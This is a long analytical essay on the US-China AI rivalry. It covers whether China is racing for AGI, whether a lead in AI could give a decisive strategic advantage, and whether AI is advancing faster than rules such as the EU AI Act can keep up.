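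The argument from compute has a similar problem. Liu found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise compute, which she considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is good evidence against a state-led project in China. But private companies own most of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States, and few people take this as evidence that nobody there is trying to build AGI. The US government has not always acted as if it were in a race either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened the chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

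### Evidence that China wants AGI too

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Their statements are the most direct evidence against the claim that the AGI race is purely between American companies, but they do not show that the Chinese government shares the ambition. Chinese founders also have the same reasons as American ones to promise investors and recruits something spectacular.

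"AGI" may also mean something different in China. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a versatile tool more than a rival to the human mind. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that training ever larger language models will produce AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner (the highest prize in computer science), argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, China's investment in robots is partly an investment in AGI, although American analysts usually count it as diffusion.

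China's official language has changed a little. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes an intention to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads the phrase as cautious and uncommitted, and it is much less specific than the deadlines and sums of money in the 2017 plan. Even so, the Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, which the lower-ranking AI+ Initiative did not. Because the Chinese term is ambiguous, it is hard to say how much has changed.

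The language changed in September 2026, when Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington. According to Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), the two leaders said their countries should draw on their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other". Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine, and leaders tend to say such things at summits, so the phrase is weaker evidence of Chinese aims than a planning document, which officials have to carry out.

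Published documents are limited evidence, because a government secretly racing for AGI would not announce it in a plan. Reuters has reported that China told its leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, which suggests that Beijing thinks they know something worth protecting. But a secret effort on the American scale would be difficult to hide for long, because it would need a great deal of electricity and enormous numbers of chips, many of them taken from companies that are already short of them. Nobody outside the Chinese government can rule out a small secret programme.

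### Racing without a shared goal

Even if the two governments have different goals, they can still be racing, because both need advanced chips, good researchers and foreign customers. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, agreed with Chan on the Brookings podcast that "race" is an oversimplification. But he thought the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China", where he saw a political and economic imperative behind it, while American politicians mostly used it to justify policies after the fact. This is nearly the reverse of Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. The two accounts are compatible if Edelman means a race for industrial leadership and Ó hÉigeartaigh means a race for superintelligence.

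The two countries' goals have also moved closer together since 2025. Sacks proposed that winning means getting the world to use American technology. By that definition, China is a direct competitor, because its developers publish cheap open-weight models that companies anywhere can adopt. Edelman said some American companies privately admit to using Chinese models, despite their unease, because they cost about 5 per cent as much as American ones. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where the United States invested heavily and still ended up relying on hardware made elsewhere.

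A country may also get close to AGI without setting out to build it. A manufacturer that wants AI to plan production, write software and deal with suppliers will prefer a model that does all of these well. Competition for such customers gives developers a commercial reason to make their models more general and more capable, whatever the Party thinks about AGI. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within about five months of the best American models, as far as outsiders can tell without a crash government program to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative therefore offers only limited reassurance to people who fear AGI no matter who builds it.

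The difference in goals matters more for how much risk a government should accept to stay ahead. Leaders might accept greater dangers to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage than to protect exports, because a country can try to win back lost customers but may never get another chance to overcome such an advantage. Whether AI could give anyone that advantage is a separate question from whether China is seeking it. But American officials who justify taking large risks by saying that China is rushing to build superintelligence are relying on the claim about the race that has the least evidence.

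### Whether the story makes itself true

The worry that talk of an AI race could start one is older than ChatGPT. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, cited 2018 work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave for the point that the story of a race carries its own risks, separate from those of a real race. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true through what it leads people to do. Scholars of international relations call the mechanism a security dilemma. Washington expects a race, so it restricts chip sales and speeds up its own development. Beijing cannot tell whether this is defensive, assumes that it may not be, and invests more. Washington then treats the new investment as proof that it was right to expect a race.

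The documents show parts of this cycle. The State Council justified its 2017 plan by citing other countries' strategies. Schmidt and Work then justified theirs by citing China's ambition to lead the world within a decade. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers turned to more efficient models after the chip controls. Chan said the controls also gave Chinese policymakers a strong incentive to make chips at home.

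It is uncertain how much of this the race story caused. In 2017, five years before the broad controls, the State Council was already complaining that China lacked high-end chips, so China would probably have tried to make its own anyway. Kulacki, a critic of the restrictions, accepts that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without them. The Beijing Review article describes a technological security dilemma, in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance. But Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine, and it has its own reasons for publishing an explanation that starts with American restrictions.

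The cycle has also produced a contest over chips, but it is much less clear that it has produced one over AGI. The new phrase in the Five-Year Plan could be an early sign of an AGI contest. It could equally be a response to the models, which had become far more capable by 2026 and would have made AGI harder for any planner to ignore.

Sinica Podcast, a programme about China, broadcast a panel on whether "rivalry" was the right word for what the two countries are doing in technology. One answer was "yes, because both sides believe it is". If that is right, the belief has made the rivalry real, and showing that American companies exaggerated the race in 2017 would not be enough to end it now, because each government would still have to deal with what the other has since built and banned.

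The idea of a race may also be affecting debates inside China. Policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. A single remark doesn't show that any policy changed. If Beijing did decide to race for AGI, one of the first visible signs would probably be the state taking control of compute, because China has too few advanced chips to divide among many companies and still train the largest models. Liu had found no such move when she wrote in the spring of 2026.

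## Would a lead in AI decide the wider contest between the two countries?

China and the United States also compete over Taiwan, trade, alliances and influence in poorer countries. Specialists disagree about how much a lead in AI would help in any of these areas. Governments and companies have no clear vision of what "winning" looks like or what their investments will return, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*. Some researchers expect a short lead in the most advanced AI to grow until whoever holds it can dominate everyone else. Others expect power to go to the country that uses AI most widely, whoever invents it.

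### From a lead of months to dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* quotes his definition, which requires technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Even being the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 did not allow the United States to dictate to the Soviet Union. In an online reading group on the book, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that America could have dominated the world in those years by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

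For a lead in AI to clear Bostrom's bar, four things have to happen:

1. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.
2. The leader's small head start grows as a result.
3. The leader turns its better AI into weapons and economic output.
4. Rivals fail to catch up by copying or stealing, and have no other way to hold the leader off.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", that a lead in AI would decide the wider contest. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, inventing new technology day and night.

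A small part of this is already visible. Developers use their own models to write much of their code. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to invent algorithms, had made one calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23 per cent faster. But this shortened the training as a whole by only 1 per cent, because most of the time went on other things. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

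overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does half the work of research ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI worked instantly, it would have to do 90 per cent of the work to make research ten times as fast. Much of the rest may be waiting for experiments to run, and how long that takes depends on how much compute the developer has.

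Researchers' own impressions are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The models were far weaker than today's, so the trial no longer shows how much AI helps, but it is still a good reason to prefer timed comparisons to developers' estimates.

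Suppose that AI does make research much faster, and that China follows the same path as the United States a fixed number of months behind. The gap in months stays the same, but each month contains more progress:

gap in years of ordinary progress = speed-up × lead in years

If research went ten times as fast, the current American lead of four to ten months would equal about three to eight years of progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner compares a decisive lead to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Research would have to go 24 to 90 times as fast to turn a lead of four to ten months into one of 20 to 30 years.

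Aschenbrenner forecasts a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is only a little over ten times the ordinary pace. At that rate, a gap like the one in the Gulf War would require a lead of two or three years, much longer than the United States has. He adds that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a very rapid takeoff, because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far superior. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, similarly argued that a lead of 3 years could be enough if AI made technology advance 10 times as fast, or 0.3 years if it advanced 100 times as fast. Either lead equals 30 years of ordinary progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in KatjaGrace's reading group, also thought very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the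 world. Without such fast change, he saw little reason "to think of AI as exceptional".

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anybody. If AI and robots can do most work, a larger economy can build more of them, so growth may keep accelerating. The leader could then pull further ahead, whereas two economies growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. Forethought calculates that the leader could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output, "but only if it was trying hard to do so".

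The condition about trying hard matters a great deal. If the leader starts level with the rest of the world combined, and everyone else follows the same path ten months later, its lead is whatever it grew in those ten months. At 3 per cent a year, that is about 2.5 per cent. To reach 99 per cent of world output, it would have to grow about a hundredfold in ten months or hold the others back. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled a far more modest gain, in which an economy that embraces AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster each year. After the model's 20 years, the economy would be roughly twice as large as it would otherwise have been. That would be an extraordinary gain, but rivals would have two decades to respond.

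### Theft, copying and factories

Aschenbrenner himself expects China to wipe out the American lead by theft unless American laboratories improve their security. If Chinese spies copied the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own rapid cycle of improvement and might move faster by taking less care. Legal copying can also be quick, as it was with OpenAI's o1.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spying and copying happen at human speed, so a country with much faster research would outrun them. This seems right for know-how that people carry in their heads but wrong for model weights, because a thief gets the benefit of all the research behind a model at once. Distillation can also be automated. Kokotajlo accepts that his argument fails if AI speeds up leaks tenfold or more. AI Impacts published his essay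 and also his paraphrase of the common objection that other projects will always be only slightly less powerful and that coalitions will form against the frontrunner.

So far there is little sign that a lead in AI helps the leader pull further ahead, because China's lag has risen and fallen since 2023 without steadily growing. An analyst of Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute doubts that either country will gain a decisive advantage, because China is behind "but not by years". But three years is a short record, and for most of it AI could do very little research. The lag has probably widened since July 2026, which could be the start of a trend or another temporary swing. The lead in models used for research may also be larger than the lead in released models, because developers can use a new model for research months before they release it.

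Turning better AI into better weapons takes longer than copying software. In the Gulf War, the coalition's advantage came from equipment its soldiers already had and had trained on. American agencies may struggle to prepare in the same way with AI. Kahl and Mitre wrote in July 2025 that the agencies lacked early access to the latest models, bought technology slowly and resisted changes to how they worked. China's policy of civil-military fusion, which requires civilian companies to help the armed forces, gives it an advantage here. Even a perfect battle plan has limits. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that even if an AI found the easiest route through prepared defences, that route "would still be far from free".

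Materials may also be a problem. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a Chinese "chokehold" over critical raw materials and parts that industrial robots need, such as magnets and batteries. An American robot boom might therefore depend on Chinese suppliers, at least until the United States and its allies built their own supply.

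### Whether AI could overcome nuclear weapons

The political scientist James Fearon argues that even an enormous lead in AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he uses North Korea as an example. It has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy by comparison, and before nuclear weapons it would have needed a powerful ally to survive against a determined major power. Now its own nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and having thousands more warheads has not helped the United States make it stop building them.

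To overcome nuclear deterrence, a country would need to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let a country do both. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, drones the size of mice would sabotage weapons, and factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every missile.

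Fearon replies that a successful first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together. If it needed 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, they would all work only 37 per cent of the time. Backups would improve those odds, though decoys would lower them. The defender also has many ways to make its weapons harder to find or stop, such as hiding submarines in large inland lakes, using missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

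The disagreement is mostly about time. Fearon's countermeasures take years to build, and the defender might not have that long if military technology advanced by decades in a few months. China would be more exposed than Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. Fearon's claim covers only states that have made their weapons hard to destroy. He also complains that people can always answer him by imagining a more powerful AI, such as one that brainwashes generals. Fearon's argument is the stronger one for a well-hidden arsenal, because an attacker would need to be almost certain of success when the defender needs only a few surviving warheads.

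AI could still matter a lot in a conventional war. Fearon accepts that early users of new battlefield technology can win territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. He thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could shut down its enemy's command networks while protecting its own might also win conventional battles for a time. But he guesses that AI will usually favour defenders, because they don't have to cross open ground.

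If a war over Taiwan began, the losing side could still threaten to use nuclear weapons. Fearon describes such crises as auctions, in which each side bids by showing how much risk of nuclear war it will accept. The side with the better AI could therefore lose to the side that cares more about Taiwan.

### The case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses economic history to argue that general-purpose technologies raise a country's power mainly through widespread use, which takes decades. These technologies, such as steam power and electricity, keep improving for a long time, are used in many industries and lead to further inventions. His view differs from the common theory that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. He argues that the country that benefits most is the one with enough ordinary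 engineers to adapt the technology to thousands of workplaces.

One of his cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. On the common theory, Germany should have done so. An English chemist, William Perkin, made the first commercial synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1913 German companies were making most of the world's synthetic dyes. Germany was also ahead in much of science. Yet the United States pulled ahead in productivity across the economy.

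Ding's explanation is machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal into precise shapes and let factories make interchangeable parts. American gunmakers were early users, and the methods spread to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Britain had invented many of the early machine tools, but the United States used them more widely. Its technical colleges, some funded by land grants from Congress starting in 1862, trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. Engineers also agreed on standard screw threads so that parts from different factories would fit together. The process took about half a century.

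If AI follows this pattern, a lead of four to ten months will matter little, because both countries will spend decades learning to use it. There are good reasons to doubt that AI will follow it. Ding bases the pattern on only a few industrial revolutions. Earlier technologies such as the electric motor couldn't help with their own adoption, but an AI agent may be able to write the software that connects it to a company's records. AI is also spreading quickly. According to Foreign Affairs, Stanford researchers found that models running on people's own devices could accurately answer 71 per cent of queries in 2025, up from 23 per cent in 2023.

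Politics can also decide who gets to use a technology. Daniel Drezner titled his contribution to a 2025 discussion of the book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*) "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". An apolitical theory would miss export controls, for example. American chip restrictions affect how many Chinese companies can run AI, as well as how good Chinese models are.

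Kahl and Mitre combine the two views by dividing the contest into five races. The countries compete to invent the best AI, to put it into their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to put it into their economies, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries use. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should want to avoid. They think the United States may have a narrow lead in invention, but that its position in the other races is far more precarious.

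In January 2026 Kahl took the idea further in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs. He expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American companies leading in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models and put AI into machines and factories. He estimates that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. This advantage should help American companies spread AI as well as invent it, but it will help less with robots and other devices that run small models on their own chips.

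### Which country uses AI more

China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI, according to Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*. Asia Times similarly describes America as building AI while China deploys it. Their figures measure quite different things:

| Measure | Finding | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots (Klaassen and McDonald) | China deploys more than the rest of the world combined | Factory machines, with or without AI |
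| Ports (Klaassen and McDonald) | 18 fully automated terminals in China, 27 more under construction | Automated terminals, whatever technology they use |
| Use by firms (Klaassen and McDonald) | 40% of firms in the US and Europe | Firms with AI in their work, however little they use it |
| Hospitals (Klaassen and McDonald) | DeepSeek in 260 Chinese hospitals | Hospitals that have the model, not patients it helps |
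| Open-weight models (Asia Times) | Chinese models lead in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Downloads, not users or revenue |
| Humanoid robots (Asia Times) | More than 5,000 made by Unitree, a Chinese company | Robots built, not work done |
| Investment (Asia Times) | About $650 billion by four American companies in 2026; $53 billion by Alibaba over three years | Planned spending, which is not yet use |

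China has a large lead in industrial robots. This is partly because it has about 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million, but China has also passed Germany and Japan in robots per worker. Many industrial robots, however, repeat fixed movements and do not depend on language models. China's wide use of robots shows that its factories are good at adopting automation, which will probably help them adopt AI.

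The hospital figures are less impressive than they sound. The 260 hospitals are under 1 per cent of China's more than 30,000. Klaassen and McDonald also say that Agent Hospital, a 2024 Tsinghua University project, diagnoses and treats thousands of patients a day with 93 per cent accuracy. In the project's original research paper, both the doctors and the patients were AI characters, and the 93 per cent was a score on medical exam questions.

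Survey estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. When the US Census Bureau asked firms in mid-2025 whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, only about 9 per cent said they had. Klaassen and McDonald give no comparable figure for Chinese firms, so their 40 per cent figure cannot show that the West is behind. They also cite an MIT report that found 95 per cent of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss, so high adoption may not mean economic gain in either country.

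Downloads are good evidence that developers around the world like Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive has said the company relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. But the ranking leaves out closed models, including the main products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Downloads also don't measure use, since one company might download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while another downloads it every time it starts a server. American laboratories still dominate in direct revenue, according to Asia Times.

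Military use of AI is the hardest to compare. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Those ceilings don't show how many units use the models or whether those units fight better. China's armed forces publish much less about what they buy.

Ding argued in a 2023 article that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. He called this a "diffusion deficit" and pointed to how slowly ordinary Chinese businesses had adopted earlier digital technologies. If this is still true, his theory favours the United States. The robot figures suggest that he is wrong about factories, but there is no good evidence that Chinese offices use AI more or better than American ones. Lack of money could also hold China back. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, reports that local governments provided two-thirds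 of China's science and technology funding in 2022, and that falling property and tax revenues now threaten that funding.

### What would tell the two cases apart

CNAS (2026) found that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China had been studied less rigorously than the technology itself. Its own report assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and uses "informed speculation" to work out what would follow.

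AI research is the most important area to watch. If AI is speeding it up, the best models should improve faster than their recent 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and keep doing so for several releases. Faster progress alone would not be enough evidence, because it could also come from developers buying more chips. Stronger evidence would be a developer getting the same improvement with fewer people and less compute for experiments. Developers could directly test whether AI speeds up research by timing teams with and without their newest model on similar projects.

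If a lead in AI helps a country extend that lead, Chinese developers should take longer to reproduce each new American advance. If the Chinese lag is still between four and 14 months in 2028, and AI is doing most of the research in both countries, the argument that a lead gives a decisive advantage will look much weaker.

The diffusion theory instead predicts that countries with slightly worse models but better adoption will gain more in productivity than countries with the best models and poor adoption. Economists could test this by comparing output per worker in similar factories or hospitals in the two countries, allowing for differences in wages and equipment. Such gains would probably appear slowly, so finding none in 2026 would be only weak evidence against the theory.

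Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, advise governments to plan for several futures, which differ in whether progress accelerates towards superintelligence, whether rivals can easily replicate breakthroughs, and whether China is aiming to build the most advanced AI or to spread its use widely. The first two questions matter most in judging the effect of a lead. If AI makes research less than ten times as fast and copying continues at about its present rate, the American lead will give the United States at most a few years' advantage in technology. The contest would then depend more on adoption, factories, energy and allies, and AI would be one large influence among several.

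If research goes dozens of times as fast and the leader keeps its models secure, a lead of several months could amount to decades of technological progress. The leader could probably win most conventional wars, though it could not safely invade a country with a well-hidden nuclear arsenal. The evidence fits the slower case much better, but it comes mostly from a period when people did nearly all the research. Any speedup would begin inside a few companies, with models that nobody outside has used, so governments that rely on public releases could learn of it months late.

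## Is AI advancing faster than governments can make rules?

A government that finds out about a dangerous AI ability may still need new legal powers to deal with it, and getting them can take years. Policy scholars call the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it the "pacing problem". In 2009, the technology writer Larry Downes stated as a general law that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change in small steps. The American law professor Gary Marchant and two colleagues used the term "pacing problem" in the title of a 2011 book.

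*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls binding AI law a patchwork that lags behind both AI's abilities and companies' use of it, but the paper studies what large companies disclose and doesn't measure the lag. The best record for measuring it comes from the European Union. Although the EU is not one of the two main rivals, its AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and American and Chinese companies have to follow it if they sell in Europe.

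### Acting too early or too late

Regulating a technology sooner often fails to solve the pacing problem. David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in Britain, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

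One of his examples was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early 1900s, whose members thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance that the commission could make recommendations about, but any rules it wrote for smog or traffic jams would have been guesswork.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, because forecasts will often be wrong. A government worried about the pacing problem will want to legislate early. If it also takes Collingridge seriously, it will want those early laws to be easy to amend.

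AI is already becoming harder to change as more companies use it. Among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33 per cent in January 2026 to 42 per cent in August, according to Census Bureau figures that Saeri and colleagues cite. Many of those companies would object if a later rule made them replace a system they had come to rely on.

### How fast AI is improving

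AI models have improved quickly on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Prices have fallen quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year, or halves roughly every three months. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes some of this drop to competition between sellers. It gives a more cautious estimate for the underlying cost of compute, which it says falls fourfold a year.

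They also multiply together three trends behind AI progress. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on compute grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". AI's abilities may grow much more slowly, because each improvement could take far more compute than the last.

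METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It gives models software tasks that people have also done, fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists this length as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached about 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (fasterplease).

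GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the increase from four minutes to 12 hours took 35 months. That means it doubled slightly faster than every five months. The 12-hour estimate is rough because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it would fail. METR's range for the model is five to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from three and a half to more than five and a half months. Saeri and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

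The task lengths probably overstate what AI can do at work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that METR's task lengths at 80 per cent success are much shorter. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score every task and that none involves dealing with other people or agents. METR has acknowledged both differences from real work.

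Evidence from real work supports the critics on how capable AI is, but not on how fast it is improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If METR's figure of 16 hours applied to this work, agents should have been completing more than half of such tasks months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from similar data that AI's progress on real work is much slower than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. But both of OpenAI's success rates had at least doubled since March, when they were 23 and 13 per cent.

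*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with new tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. One task required models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

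This disagreement has limited importance for lawmakers. Even by OpenAI's less favorable measure, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and few legislatures can pass a major law in that time.

### How long the rules took

The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, spent much of that time agreeing on a text. Parliament adopted its opening position by 499 votes to 28 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Historic Timeline*) and held its final vote in March 2024, according to the privacy think tank FPF (2024). Most of the Act's duties did not apply as soon as it entered into force, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists their start dates.

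| Date | Stage of the EU AI Act | Full months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 25 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal | 31 |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text | 34 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves the final text | 37 |
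| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes delaying the high-risk rules | 54 |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree on the delay | 60 |
| 27 July 2026 | Delay enters into force | 63 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | 63 |
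| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban applies | 67 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products (originally August 2027) | 87 |

High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The 2021 proposal centred on these systems, but the rules for them will be the last to apply.

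When the Commission proposed the delay, its executive vice president Henna Virkkunen said it was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. She wanted technical standards and guidelines to be ready first. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives the same reason and adds that national authorities were late too. Standards turn a general duty into instructions. A software supplier may have to make a hiring tool "accurate", for example, and a standard would specify how to test it and which results are good enough.

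Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay only gives Brussels more time. The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a company that starts selling a hiring tool before the new deadline can keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. AI products change often, so many will lose this exemption, but the exemption still gives companies a reason to launch early.

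The delay became law after eight months, six days before the original deadline. The EU can evidently legislate within a year when the subject is narrow and the deadline is close.

China and California have produced AI rules faster than the EU did. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect about four months later, on 15 August. The regulator worked under existing laws, so it didn't need new legislation, and it labelled the measures "interim".

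California took almost 23 months to bring in safety rules for the largest AI developers. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but it failed. He introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, about twelve months later, which is quick for a law. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

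### What new models did to the European draft

When the Commission proposed the AI Act, OpenAI's newest main model was GPT-3. By the time the Act entered into force, OpenAI had released GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, had reached Claude 3. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6, so the rules for hiring tools will take effect at least four model generations, by OpenAI's numbering, after the Commission drafted them.

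The Commission had tried to write a law that would survive such changes. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the proposal, describes a "technology-neutral" definition of AI and four levels of risk. The level depended on a system's purpose, so the draft banned social scoring by governments, put strict duties on hiring tools, and left most other software alone.

This works for a system with one purpose, but OpenAI doesn't know in advance what a customer will use GPT-4 for. Under the draft, most duties would have fallen on whoever turned such a model into a hiring tool, though only the model's developer could properly test or fix the model.

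The lawmakers spent much of the next two years fixing this. The Council's position, agreed six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, already covered general-purpose AI but left the detailed requirements for later. Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. The December 2023 deal gave general-purpose models their own chapter, with extra duties for any that pose "systemic risk". Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

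These duties applied 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could fine companies for breaking them only after 44 months. China's measures took effect after eight and a half months. The EU had started work on its Act by April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so the Act is a poor example of governments starting too late and a better example of the Collingridge dilemma. GPT-3 had been out for ten months by then, and officials could have guessed that general-purpose models would matter, but few people were using them and there was little evidence of harm on which to base rules.

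### Whether the two speeds can be compared

Benchmark scores and legal timetables are not measured in the same units. A model's score can rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months, but few people would want laws to change that fast. Fraud laws did not need rewriting each time criminals began using better telephones. Similarly, requiring a person to oversee a hiring tool makes as much sense for a model from 2026 as for one from 2021.

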